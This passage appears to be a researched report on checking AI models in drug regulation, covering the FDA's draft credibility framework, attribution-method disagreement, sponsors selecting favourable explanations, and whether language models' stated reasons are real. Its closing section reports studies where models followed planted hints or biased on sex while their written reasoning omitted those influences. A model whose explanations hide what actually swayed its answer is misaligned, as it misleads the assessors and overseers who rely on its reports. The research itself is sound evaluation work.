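5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

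The FDA illustrates the first three with a hypothetical drug, Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant was observed for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to send low-risk participants home, so the question is which participants are low risk. A model will predict each person's risk from laboratory values and characteristics recorded before treatment, and that prediction alone will determine who stays for observation.

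Model risk combines two judgements: how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence (model influence) and how bad the outcome could be if the decision is wrong (decision consequence). Model risk is high for Drug A because both are high. The model's output is the only evidence used in the decision, and someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

In the FDA's other example, a model checks photographs of vials to see whether they contain the right volume of Drug B. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

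A sponsor could make the same argument for a benefit-risk score. A wrong approval or refusal can do great harm, but if assessors only consult the score alongside the trial data, its influence is low and the model risk is medium. However, an assessor who sees 0.54 before reading the evidence may give the score more influence than the sponsor's plan stated. The score also lacks the check available for the vials, where a faulty model would sooner or later disagree with the measured volume of liquid.

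### What sponsors have to disclose and test

The FDA acknowledges that it may be hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions. Its remedy is "methodological transparency", a detailed account of how the sponsor built the model. In step 4, the sponsor describes the model's inputs, outputs, architecture, features and parameters, how it selected the features, and why it chose this kind of model. The sponsor also explains where the training data came from, how people labelled them, and why they are relevant and reliable. The FDA may want only a little of this detail for a low-risk model, but all of it and more for a high-risk one.

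The draft does not call for an explanation of any individual output. Draft Annex 22 names SHAP and LIME, but the FDA "does not endorse the use of any specific AI approach or technique". A sponsor could submit an interpretable model or a neural network, with or without a SHAP chart, and would still have to show that it works. Even without such explanations, the required disclosures could expose some bad models. An assessor could see that company size was a listed feature, for example, though not how much it affected the output.

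The test data must be independent of the data used to develop the model. They could come from a different clinical trial or health system, for example. The sponsor should compare the model's predictions with observed results, report performance with confidence intervals, and describe the reference method, which is the procedure that supplied the correct answers for the test. If a person will work with the model, the sponsor should test how well the two perform together.

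If a model falls short in step 7, the sponsor can add other evidence so that the model has less influence, collect more development data or test more rigorously, add controls, or change the modelling approach. Otherwise, the sponsor has to revise or abandon the context of use.

The FDA has not finalised this guidance. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* still listed it as awaiting finalisation in mid-2026, and there is no sign of a final version since. Even a final version would not be binding. Fakhouri, whom the draft names as its contact for drugs, told Bilodeau in July that it was unclear who now led the FDA's agency-wide work on AI. Sponsors have not waited for final guidance to use AI, and the FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.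 In January 2026 the FDA also published ten principles for AI in drug development, written with the EMA.

### Choosing something to test against

With Drug A, each participant either has the reaction or doesn't, so a sponsor can count the model's mistakes. But if a model gives a new drug a benefit-risk score of 0.54, no later event will show that the score should have been 0.60. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) notes that in some clinical cases there may be no truth that all doctors agree on, and counts this as an argument against demanding explanations, but it is at least as big a problem for testing.

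A sponsor might avoid this problem by testing whether the model can predict if the FDA would approve a drug, since the FDA eventually supplies the answer. A company deciding whether to apply might reasonably want such a model. But an assessor has to decide whether the FDA *should* approve the drug, and a good record of predicting approvals doesn't establish that a model can judge this well. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends beginning any assessment by asking whether the target is clearly defined and whether the measurements support it. A benefit-risk model tested against past approvals doesn't meet the second condition unless one assumes that those approvals were right.

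### The Net-Benefit Score

The Net-Benefit Score, proposed in 2020, makes that assumption openly. Its developers wanted to turn the FDA's Benefit-Risk Framework into a single number and worked backwards from the agency's past decisions. They began with 220 new drugs and biological products approved from 2015 to 2019 and kept the 185 whose published reviews included the framework's grid. A former regulatory medical officer converted the wording of each grid into ratings, and a pharmacist checked the work. People did all the coding, but a language model could now do it and would face the same problem with testing.

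The gross benefit comes from multiplying ratings for the severity of the condition, how common it is, the lack of other treatments, and the strength of the efficacy data. Each risk gets a score for its severity and frequency, minus a credit for measures to control it, such as a warning on the label. The credit can't exceed the risk. The final score is:

Net-Benefit Score = gross benefit − Σ (risk − credit for controlling it)

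A positive score means the benefits outweigh the risks, and it predicts approval. Suppose a drug has a gross benefit of 60 and two risks, scored 12 and 6, with credits of 4 and 2. Subtracting the credits leaves a risk of 8 + 4 = 12, so the drug's Net-Benefit Score is 60 − 12 = 48.

The credit a control receives depends on how burdensome it is, not how well it works. A pregnancy registry receives much more credit than a label warning, even if the warning prevents more harm. An assessor might well object to that rule, but testing the score against approvals probably wouldn't reveal it.

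All 185 products in the sample had been approved, because the FDA doesn't publish its reviews of applications it turns down. A rule that gave every drug a score of +1 would therefore have predicted every decision correctly. The developers would need examples of both acceptable and unacceptable drugs to find out whether a score can separate them. They also couldn't calculate an AUROC, because that requires comparing the scores of approved and refused drugs.

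The developers also adjusted the scoring to fit the results. They reasoned that every product should score above zero because the FDA had approved them all. To bring the tool close to 100% accuracy, they capped benefits and gave extra weight to drugs for rare diseases. The inputs also depended on the decisions, because FDA reviewers fill in the grid partly to explain their conclusions. A grid from an approved drug's file will therefore usually make the benefits look larger than the risks, and a score taken from it mostly converts the reviewers' favourable opinion into a number.

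The developers offered a second measure, the gross benefit divided by the remaining risk, which should be above 1 for an approved drug. The drug in the example has a ratio of 60 / 12 = 5. Another drug with a gross benefit of 30 and a remaining risk of 5 would have a lower net score, 25, but a higher ratio, 6. Similarly, in the real data, products reviewed by the FDA's oncology division averaged a much higher net score than those reviewed by dermatology (76 versus 37) but a slightly lower ratio (12.39 versus 12.58). The FDA's decisions can't be used to determine which measure ranks drugs better, because both predict approval whenever a drug's gross benefit exceeds its remaining risk.

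The developers called this an early stage of research. They advised people to read the results only as negative, low, medium or high, and said the method needed checking with other raters and on new applications.

### Why matching past decisions isn't enough

Adding refused drugs would make the test much better, but it would still measure how closely a model imitates regulators. Suppose regulators decided 100 applications and got 5 wrong, though nobody knows which. A model that judged every drug correctly would score 95%, below the 100% scored by a model that copied every decision.

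The copied mistakes may also be systematic. RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* describes growing concern about outside influence on FDA decisions, and research suggesting that this influence is hard to measure. If large companies had an unfair advantage, a model that learned to favour them would match past decisions better than one that ignored company size.

A model that imitates a regulator's past decisions can still be useful. The regulator could run it on each new application and look again whenever its output differed from the assessors' decision. The mismatch might reveal an inconsistency between two review teams, or the new case might really be unlike earlier ones. Assessors would have to work out which, because they couldn't infer it from how often the model had matched past decisions.

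Testing a model against an expert panel's verdict instead of past decisions would not solve the problem, because the panel may change its verdict. The EMA regulators who modelled belimumab changed their ranking when they set one weight to zero, so a model that matched their first ranking would not have matched their final one.

### Testing the parts of a score

Supporters of testing can reply that a benefit-risk score contains many factual claims, which a sponsor can test one at a time. The clearest example is a predicted rate of side effects. The network estimates a 6% rate of serious harm in older patients, and there is a true rate to compare this with, even if nobody knows it when the sponsor applies.

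Before approval, the assessor can check how accurately the network predicted harm rates in older patients for other drugs whose rates are already known. The new drug would lose its lead if the network had underestimated its harm rate by more than 1.3 percentage points. If the network had made underestimates that large for 2 of 40 comparable drugs (an invented figure), the assessor could roughly estimate the chance that the ranking is wrong. An average error over all 40 would be less useful, because overestimates would cancel out underestimates.

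After approval, the regulator can check the estimate against the patients who take the drug. If 30 of the first 500 older patients suffered serious harm, the observed rate would be 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 8%, so the regulator couldn't rule out 7.3%. With 120 cases in 2,000 patients, the range would narrow to about 5% to 7%, and the assessor could be fairly confident that the new drug's lead didn't depend on an underestimate of harm.

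Even a test like this doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, which is a value judgement. Suppose the model for Drug A puts 300 test participants in the low-risk group and none of them has the reaction. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate in that group could still be as high as about 1%. The sponsor and the FDA have to decide whether 1% is low enough to send people home, and they should do so before they see the results.

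Assessors can also test the whole score in the few cases where the right answer is beyond dispute. If one drug is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on one, it shouldn't get a lower score. An assessor could change one input at a time and check that more serious harm never raises the score. A model that failed would be plainly defective, but passing doesn't show which of two reasonable models is better. The model with the learned deduction of 0.10 and the additive score would both pass, although they rank the new drug and the comparator in opposite orders.

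That leaves mostly the weights, along with any rule, like the deduction, that makes one effect count for more when another is present. Outcomes in patients can't settle these, so people have to justify them by argument, as they do in swing weighting, or by finding out what patients would accept. Regulators are working on standards for studies of patients' preferences, and the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists a draft international guideline on them from February 2026. Researchers can test such a study, for instance by repeating it with other patients to see whether they give similar answers. If they do, the regulator knows more about what patients want, but it still has to decide how far those preferences should determine the weights.

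## Whether feature attributions match what the model computed

A sponsor can compare a predicted harm rate with what happens to patients, but an attribution is harder to check because nobody knows each feature's true contribution to the score. Researchers have instead looked for signs that attributions are unreliable, such as explanations that disagree with each other or stay the same when the model changes. The closest evidence from a medicines regulator comes from the Swedish Medical Products Agency, whose models sort reports of side effects.

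### Four models at the Swedish agency

A side effect counts as serious if it causes death, threatens life, leads to a hospital stay or lasting disability, or results in a birth defect. People who report side effects tick a box if the case is serious, but they sometimes get this wrong, and a serious report then waits longer than it should. Dürlich and colleagues trained four language models to recognise serious reports from the text alone, using 11,988 reports for training and 3,443 later ones for testing. The models were between 81.3% and 83.0% accurate, compared with 66% for calling every report non-serious.

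The models' explanations differed much more than their accuracy. The team averaged each word's attributions over the development reports, then ranked about 17,600 words by how strongly they pointed towards "serious". They compared the models' rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Integrated gradients | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|
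| Different models, all shared words | 0.22 to 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Different models, assessors' filter terms | 0.35 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.22 |
| One model retrained ten times, all shared words | 0.65 on average | 0.17 on average |

A correlation of 0.34 means that two models put about two-thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. Part of the disagreement is harmless, because many words have attributions close to zero and their order means little. The agency's assessors had used 47 filter terms, which are words and word fragments such as those for "death" and "respiratory failure", to search for serious reports without the model. Agreement on these terms was mostly higher, and every trained model gave them higher attributions on average than other words.

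Faithful explanations of different models can disagree, because the models may rely on different words. If a report mentions both a seizure and an ambulance, one model may rely on "seizure" and another on "ambulance". The retraining results for integrated gradients support this interpretation. Copies of one model that differed only in their random starting point had much more similar explanations (0.65) than different models did (0.28 on average), so much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the models. With expected gradients, even the retrained copies agreed only weakly, so its low agreement between models is weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

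The attributions did help the team find labelling errors. The explanations for right and wrong answers looked so similar that the team began to suspect the labels. An assessor reread 345 reports that two of the models had both misclassified, and changed more than half of the labels. One cause of the errors was a rule that assessors shouldn't downgrade a report the sender had marked as serious.

The team also noticed that the models treated some features of reporting style as evidence. One was the heading "first reaction after medication", which the online form inserted automatically. It has no bearing on how serious a reaction is, but both models the team studied closely tended to count it towards "non-serious". More than 99% of the training reports with this heading came from consumers. All four models missed a larger share of serious reports from consumers than from healthcare workers,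 and correcting the labels did not remove the gap. The heading may not be the cause, since consumers also write longer and less technical reports. Deleting it and running the models again would show how much it matters.

### Two methods on one model

Comparing two methods on the same model is a clearer test, because the model can't be the source of any difference. In the Swedish results, for a model trained first on general Swedish text, integrated gradients gave words about the liver an importance of 0.061, while expected gradients gave them about zero. The comparison is rough because the team grouped the words separately for each method. Still, an assessor asking whether this model treats liver problems as a sign of seriousness could get opposite answers from the two methods.

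*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named the problem of explanation methods disagreeing about the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed, 84% had seen this happen. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on tables, text and images. For a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. When people were shown conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of their answers either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

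Medical studies comparing feature attribution methods have found anything from almost no agreement to full agreement on the top few inputs. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest rank correlation between any two of three methods was 0.11. However, one of the three measures how much accuracy falls when an input is shuffled, rather than the input's effect on the output. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* reports that SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five inputs. Logistic regression, the simplest model, had the lowest average overlap, so choosing a simple model doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME chose the same top three inputs.

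Defenders of attribution can reply that the methods answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually badly posed, because each follows from its own assumptions. This defends the mathematics well, but it doesn't help an assessor who has received one bar chart without the assumptions behind it. If another standard method would reverse the chart's conclusion, the assessor needs to know that before relying on the chart.

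Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are faithful to the model either. The MHRA's workshop suggested comparing several methods as a check, but methods that rely on the same assumption can all be wrong in the same way. Developers can also train a model so that different methods agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes. Such a model might be easier to explain, but the agreement isn't independent evidence of that, because the developer trained for it.

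### Explanations that barely depend on the model

An explanation could be stable because it ignores the model. A method that always highlighted the most medical-sounding words would produce the same explanation for every model, and assessors would probably find it convincing.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether feature attributions match what a model computed. One replaces a network's learned values with random numbers, and the other trains a network on data with shuffled labels. In both cases, a method that explains what the network learned should give a very different result. The paper applied these tests to methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Simple gradients passed, but a variant called guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture after the learned values were replaced. Some of the pictures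 looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network.

After the team randomised several layers of a network, the integrated gradients explanation still showed the outline of a bird, although the pattern of positive and negative attributions had changed completely. The method multiplies each slope by the input's distance from the baseline, so the input's shape remains visible regardless of what the network has learned. A viewer could easily have accepted the picture as an explanation of a working model.

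*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these sanity checks depend on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passed a redesigned version. A method's failure on one set of images is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a table of trial results.

The Swedish team ran a similar check by comparing each trained model's explanations with those of the same model before it had learned the task. Over all shared words, the correlations were close to zero for both methods, so the highlighted words did depend on what the models had learned. An explanation method can pass this check and still highlight the wrong words, but an assessor would have good reason to reject a method that fails it.

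### What the impossibility theorem assumes

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows why an attribution can be correct by its own definition and still mislead. It covers SHAP and integrated gradients and rests on two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary a little around its current value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that range. The second is that the model, like most neural networks, is flexible enough to behave one way near that input and another way further off.

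Suppose, to keep the example small, that a drug's score depends only on tolerability. The new drug has a tolerability of 0.60 and scores 0.54, and the baseline has a tolerability of 0.90 and scores 0.60. The attribution has to be −0.06, because attributions must add up to the difference. Now imagine two models that fit these facts:

| Tolerability | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
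| 0.60 (the new drug) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 (the baseline) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Raising tolerability to 0.70 improves the score in model A and lowers it in model B, but an assessor who saw only the −0.06 attribution couldn't tell which model the sponsor had used. More generally, the proof shows that for any attribution and any behaviour near the case, some sufficiently flexible model has both.

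To test whether real models often behave like model B, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets, though none of the networks scored medicines. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing on either task. LIME and plain gradients did better on some simple tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

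The team got its correct answers by changing one input at a time and running the model on 20 altered copies of each case. Doing this for every input of a 30-input model would take 600 runs per medicine, which is feasible if the assessor has access to the model. The method can still miss rules that involve two inputs. In the running example, an assessor who started from the comparator would have to lower serious harm and tolerability together to trigger the deduction of 0.10.

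### Tests of faithfulness also disagree

A developer can report a faithfulness score next to the explanation, but the result can depend on which test produced it. Many of these tests remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

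An invented model rates how likely a side-effect report is to be serious. The score starts at 0.20, rises to 0.80 if the report contains "ambulance" or "hospital" or both, and rises by another 0.10 if it contains "swollen". A report with all three words scores 0.90. The most important word is "ambulance" in one explanation of this score and "swollen" in another.

| Word named | Output if only this word stays | Output if only this word goes |
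|---|---|---|
| "ambulance" | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| "swollen" | 0.30 | 0.80 |

If the test is whether the named word can produce the output alone, "ambulance" is clearly better, since it produces most of the 0.90 by itself. If the test is whether the output falls when the word is removed, "swollen" is better, because "hospital" makes up for the loss of "ambulance". Both calculations are correct. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people have to justify their choice of test by the explanation's purpose.

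An assessor can test whether a model ignores company size by removing that input and checking whether the score changes. But if the model also has the number of the company's earlier approvals, that input might make up for the missing one, and the score could stay the same even though the model normally uses company size. The assessor would need to remove both inputs together.

Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to US lending, where lenders must state their principal reasons for turning someone down. They examined a bank's proposed method for choosing those reasons and found that the legal setting supported some of the method's choices but did not settle others. Draft Annex 22 gives even less guidance. A regulator that wanted to test explanations of benefit-risk scores would first have to write down what assessors should be able to conclude from those explanations.

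The baseline, the value that replaces each removed input, is also a problem for these tests. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that changing the baseline changes which attribution method scores as most faithful. Any report of a high faithfulness score should therefore state the baseline used.

Another approach is to change something inside the model and see whether the attribution predicted the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP was moderately good at predicting which features had large effects, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.28, but it did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. In the linear version of the experiment, the simple model's own weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. These figures may not apply to the clinical findings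 an assessor would see, because they come from internal features. But an assessor most needs to know the direction, because it shows whether a finding counted for or against the medicine.

### When two findings carry the same information

A faithful explanation may also reflect chance. Trial results often overlap: in a cancer trial, for example, the share of patients who respond and the average tumour shrinkage measure nearly the same thing. A model can rely on either, and the random starting point of its training may determine which.

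Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are correlated like this, no ranking of them can at once match each model, stay the same after retraining, and place every input above or below every other. If one training run produces a model that relies more on response and another produces one that relies more on shrinkage, the ranking must change between models, be wrong about one model, or leave the two inputs tied. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

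SHAP may be describing each model correctly, but it would be a mistake to read "response counted more than shrinkage" as a finding about the medicine. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the attributions and reporting ties where the inputs can't be separated. They also offer wording for developers to disclose the instability.

Averaged attributions are a problem for an assessor because they describe 25 models, and the sponsor may have used only one of them to produce the score. The sponsor could solve this by averaging the 25 scores as well. If the background data are the same, the Shapley values of the averaged model equal the average of the individual models' Shapley values, so the explanation would match the score.

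### A sponsor's choice of explanation

Having many defensible explanations matters more when the person choosing among them has a stake in the result. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers looking for a fault in their own model want the most informative explanation, while a bank that has refused a loan wants one the applicant can't contest. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can pick the explanation that suits it without anyone noticing, because post-hoc methods leave so many to choose from.

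A sponsor is somewhere between the two. It wants approval, so it gains from an explanation that makes a favourable score look well founded. But it also has to deal with the regulator again, and the regulator, unlike a loan applicant, can demand data and refuse the application. The danger is more a series of reasonable choices that all happen to help the sponsor than an outright lie. For example, the sponsor could run SHAP and LIME with several baselines, then submit the chart that gives the least prominence to a worrying harm, and every number in it would still be correct.

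Counterfactual explanations also let developers influence which explanation they report, because the nearest counterfactual depends on how they measure distance. A sponsor that preferred not to discuss serious harm could try several distance measures, choose one that produced a counterfactual about tolerability, and report only that measure. An assessor who repeated the calculation with the reported measure would get the same result and would not discover that the sponsor had tried others.

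A dishonest developer can also make explanations misleading on purpose. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied whether an auditor could detect this. In one of their examples, a company claims to report the counterfactual that changes the fewest inputs, but secretly avoids any that change a person's sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the full code for the stated procedure checks ten cases and finds nothing wrong. Checking 100 cases would have exposed eight where a better counterfactual existed. The researchers also found that random variation between runs was often larger than the effect of the cherry-picking, which makes deliberate selection hard to distinguish from chance.

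Because detection is so unreliable, Hinns and colleagues recommend setting the explanation procedure in advance. Regulators already know this practice from clinical trials, where sponsors name the main outcome and the statistical analysis before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever outcome looks best. For an explanation, the sponsor would have to commit to the method, the baseline or background data, the software settings and the random seeds. This commitment would fit in step 4 of the FDA's draft guidance, where sponsors plan the credibility checks they carry out in step 5.

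Even with a commitment of this kind, a sponsor could try every option privately and then file a plan naming the one it liked best. The regulator could prevent this by computing the explanations itself or by choosing the settings, for example by requiring the comparator from the sponsor's main trial as the baseline. If that comparator was a placebo, assessors might reasonably want a second explanation with an existing drug as the baseline, and the rules could require both.

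Choosing the settings in advance stops a sponsor from trying several and reporting the most favourable explanation, but it doesn't ensure that the explanation matches what the model computed. An assessor would still have to run the model to find out how the score responds to a change in tolerability.

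## Whether a language model's written reasons are its real reasons

A language model that scores a medicine can also give its reasons in ordinary language, which many assessors would find easier to use than a chart of attributions. But Drapeau objects that these reasons are only more output. The model generates them word by word, like any other text it writes, and its training favours text that people find fluent and convincing. Nothing in that process makes the reasons match the computation behind the score.

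*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that language models can examine their own workings, and argues that a faithful account would require separate steps for deciding and explaining. Written reasons are popular partly because they take very little computing to produce. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested them on a non-medical task, deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' own explanations were fluent but only weakly faithful. Post-hoc methods were substantially more reliable but needed much more computing.

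### The standard test

Researchers can't observe a model's real reasons directly, so they change something in the input and check how the answer and the rationale change. A faithful rationale should mention the change if it altered the answer, and shouldn't present it as a reason if it didn't. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness as the correlation, across many cases, between whether an added fact changed the answer and whether the rationale mentioned it.

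Suppose a researcher adds a favourable expert opinion to 100 applications (all figures are invented). The model's verdict changes in 40 of them, and 10 of those 40 rationales mention the opinion. The verdict stays the same in the other 60, and 15 of those rationales mention it. A quarter of the rationales in each group mention the opinion, so the correlation between a mention and a changed verdict is zero. An assessor who saw the opinion mentioned could not tell from that whether it had changed the verdict.

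In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 choose 100 times between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped only the sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned sex. On medical questions, the team also found misleading explanations of which evidence had influenced the answer.

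### Influences that the reasons leave out

Most experiments add a hint to a question and count how often the model mentions it in its written reasons. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the approach to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who planted hints such as an answer attributed to an expert. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their explanations.

In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran a larger test on reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Working that left out the hints was longer than working that mentioned them, so length and detail are not evidence that a model has given its real reasons.

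Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model judged that the model's written reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

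Some of the apparent progress since 2025 comes from the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, compared with 39% earlier, and Young thinks the likely causes include more explicit hints and a more generous judge. Classifying the same texts differently raised the overall figure to 82.6%. Comparisons within the study are safer, and there the newer models did better. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale reached 89.9%, 15 points above R1, and Qwen3.5-27B reached 68.3%, against 56.3% for an older model from the same family. Model size made little difference to the scores.

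The improvement is in the working, which a user may never see. Young also searched the working and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint:

| Model | Hint mentioned in the working | Hint mentioned in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

Keyword searches are crude, and the prompts only told the models to select an answer, so there was little reason for a short reply to include the hint. Still, the newer DeepSeek model disclosed far less in its final answers than its predecessor did. A sponsor that submits only a model's final summary would leave out the more informative text.

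Disclosure also depended on the kind of hint. The working mentioned the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but in only 53.9% when it was presented as a Stanford professor's opinion. Applications for medicines are also full of expert opinion, and the sponsor argues throughout that its drug's benefits outweigh the risks. A model could be swayed by that argument and then present the conclusion as its own.

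Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a blunter version on 100 medical exam questions, adding a line that named a wrong option as the correct answer:

| Model | Correct without the hint | Correct with the wrong hint | Explanations mentioning the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 17% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 15% | Almost none |

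Developers train these models to follow instructions, so it isn't surprising that they obey such a direct hint. The person who typed the hint doesn't need to be told about it, but an assessor reading a summary of a long application would. Claude's greater openness didn't make it less likely to follow the hint.

The same study found one clear improvement over the models of 2023. The team gave newer models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, a kind of cue that had misled older models. When B was wrong on the test question, the newer models picked it only 1% or 2% of the time, so the cue had almost no influence for their written reasons to disclose.

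Developers may also be able to train models to disclose what influenced their answers. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* rewards a model when its explanation mentions an added fact that changed the answer, or leaves out an added fact that didn't change it. An assessor would want to know whether such training also leads models to disclose influences that weren't added in training.

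### Reasons that made no difference

A rationale can also cite reasons that had no effect on the answer. Researchers test for this by deleting each cited reason from the question and checking whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues found that the answer changed for only about 10% of the reasoning steps.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, put 150 medical exam questions to six models and had each name the clinical concepts behind its answer. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited both, among other things. Deleting the heart defect from the question changed its answer, but deleting the facial features didn't. Across all questions and models, only 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when deleted.

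That figure is less bad than it sounds, because even a perfectly faithful rationale can score low on this test. Such a rationale for the additive score would cite all three criteria, because all three enter the sum. If the new drug had only the comparator's efficacy, its score would fall to 0.49 and the comparator would lead. But giving it the comparator's value for serious harm or tolerability would only widen its lead. Two of the three true reasons would therefore fail the test, and the rationale would score 33%. With a numerical score, a researcher can avoid this problem by measuring how much the score changes instead of whether the ranking flips.

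Bolla and colleagues also report that correct answers had a lower pass rate than incorrect ones (21.2% against 39.8%), and that models which kept giving the same answer did worse. They suspect that the models reach answers by shortcuts and add medical reasons afterwards. They may be right, but the test itself would produce some of this pattern. An easy question often contains several clues, any of which is enough, so deleting one may not change the answer. And if a model is unsure, its answer may change by chance after a deletion, and the deleted concept would then count as a real reason.

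The comparison between models doesn't have this flaw. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but only 8.8% of the concepts they cited were the same. Some of that gap may come from models naming the same finding differently. Even so, if a second model agrees with a benefit-risk verdict, an assessor has little more reason to believe the first model's rationale.

### LExT

A single score for the quality of an explanation would be convenient for a regulator. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) propose one, LExT (Language Explanation Trustworthiness), and try it on medical questions. It combines a plausibility score and a faithfulness score, both from 0 to 1.

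Plausibility has two parts, correctness and consistency. Correctness measures how closely the model's explanation matches an expert's, with extra weight for shared medical terms. The team added that weighting because a standard similarity measure gave a blank explanation a score of 0.31. Consistency is higher when the explanation stays equally close to the expert's across five repeats and three rewordings of the question.

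Faithfulness is the average of three measures:

- **Question answering.** A larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the measure is the share of them that the tested model judges the explanation able to answer.
- **Counterfactual stability.** The larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer. The tested model scores well if it then switches to that answer.
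- **Contextual faithfulness.** The tested model names the five most important keywords in the question, and the software removes them. The model should then reply that it lacks the information to answer. If it does, the software removes the keywords one at a time and counts how often it gives that reply.

With *P* for plausibility and *F* for faithfulness, the final score works out as:

LExT = 2*PF* / (*P* + *F*)

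This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. The team tested six small models, three of them trained specially on medical text, on QPain, a set of cases about pain treatment, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers. Three of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Dataset | Plausibility | Faithfulness | LExT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | QPain | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
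| Llama 3 | PubMedQA | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma | QPain | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Gemma | PubMedQA | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Meditron (medical) | QPain | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Meditron (medical) | PubMedQA | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Gemma had the most plausible explanations of all six models on both datasets, but its faithfulness was high on one and low on the other. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on a LExT score from a different task. Medical training didn't guarantee a good score either.

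LExT's faithfulness score only partly measures whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. The first measure checks the explanation against questions drawn from that same explanation, which doesn't test how the model reached its answer. The second gives a model a higher score for changing its answer after reading a contrary argument. Afolabi and colleagues treated very similar behaviour, following a wrong hint, as a fault. The third is closest to the standard test, but a model can do well on it by saying it doesn't know. Meditron scored 0.59 on that measure for QPain, which Shailya and colleagues attribute to its often replying "Unknown". LExT might help a developer screen out bad models, but an assessor shouldn't take a high score as evidence that a particular rationale is true.

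### A true summary with the deciding factor missing

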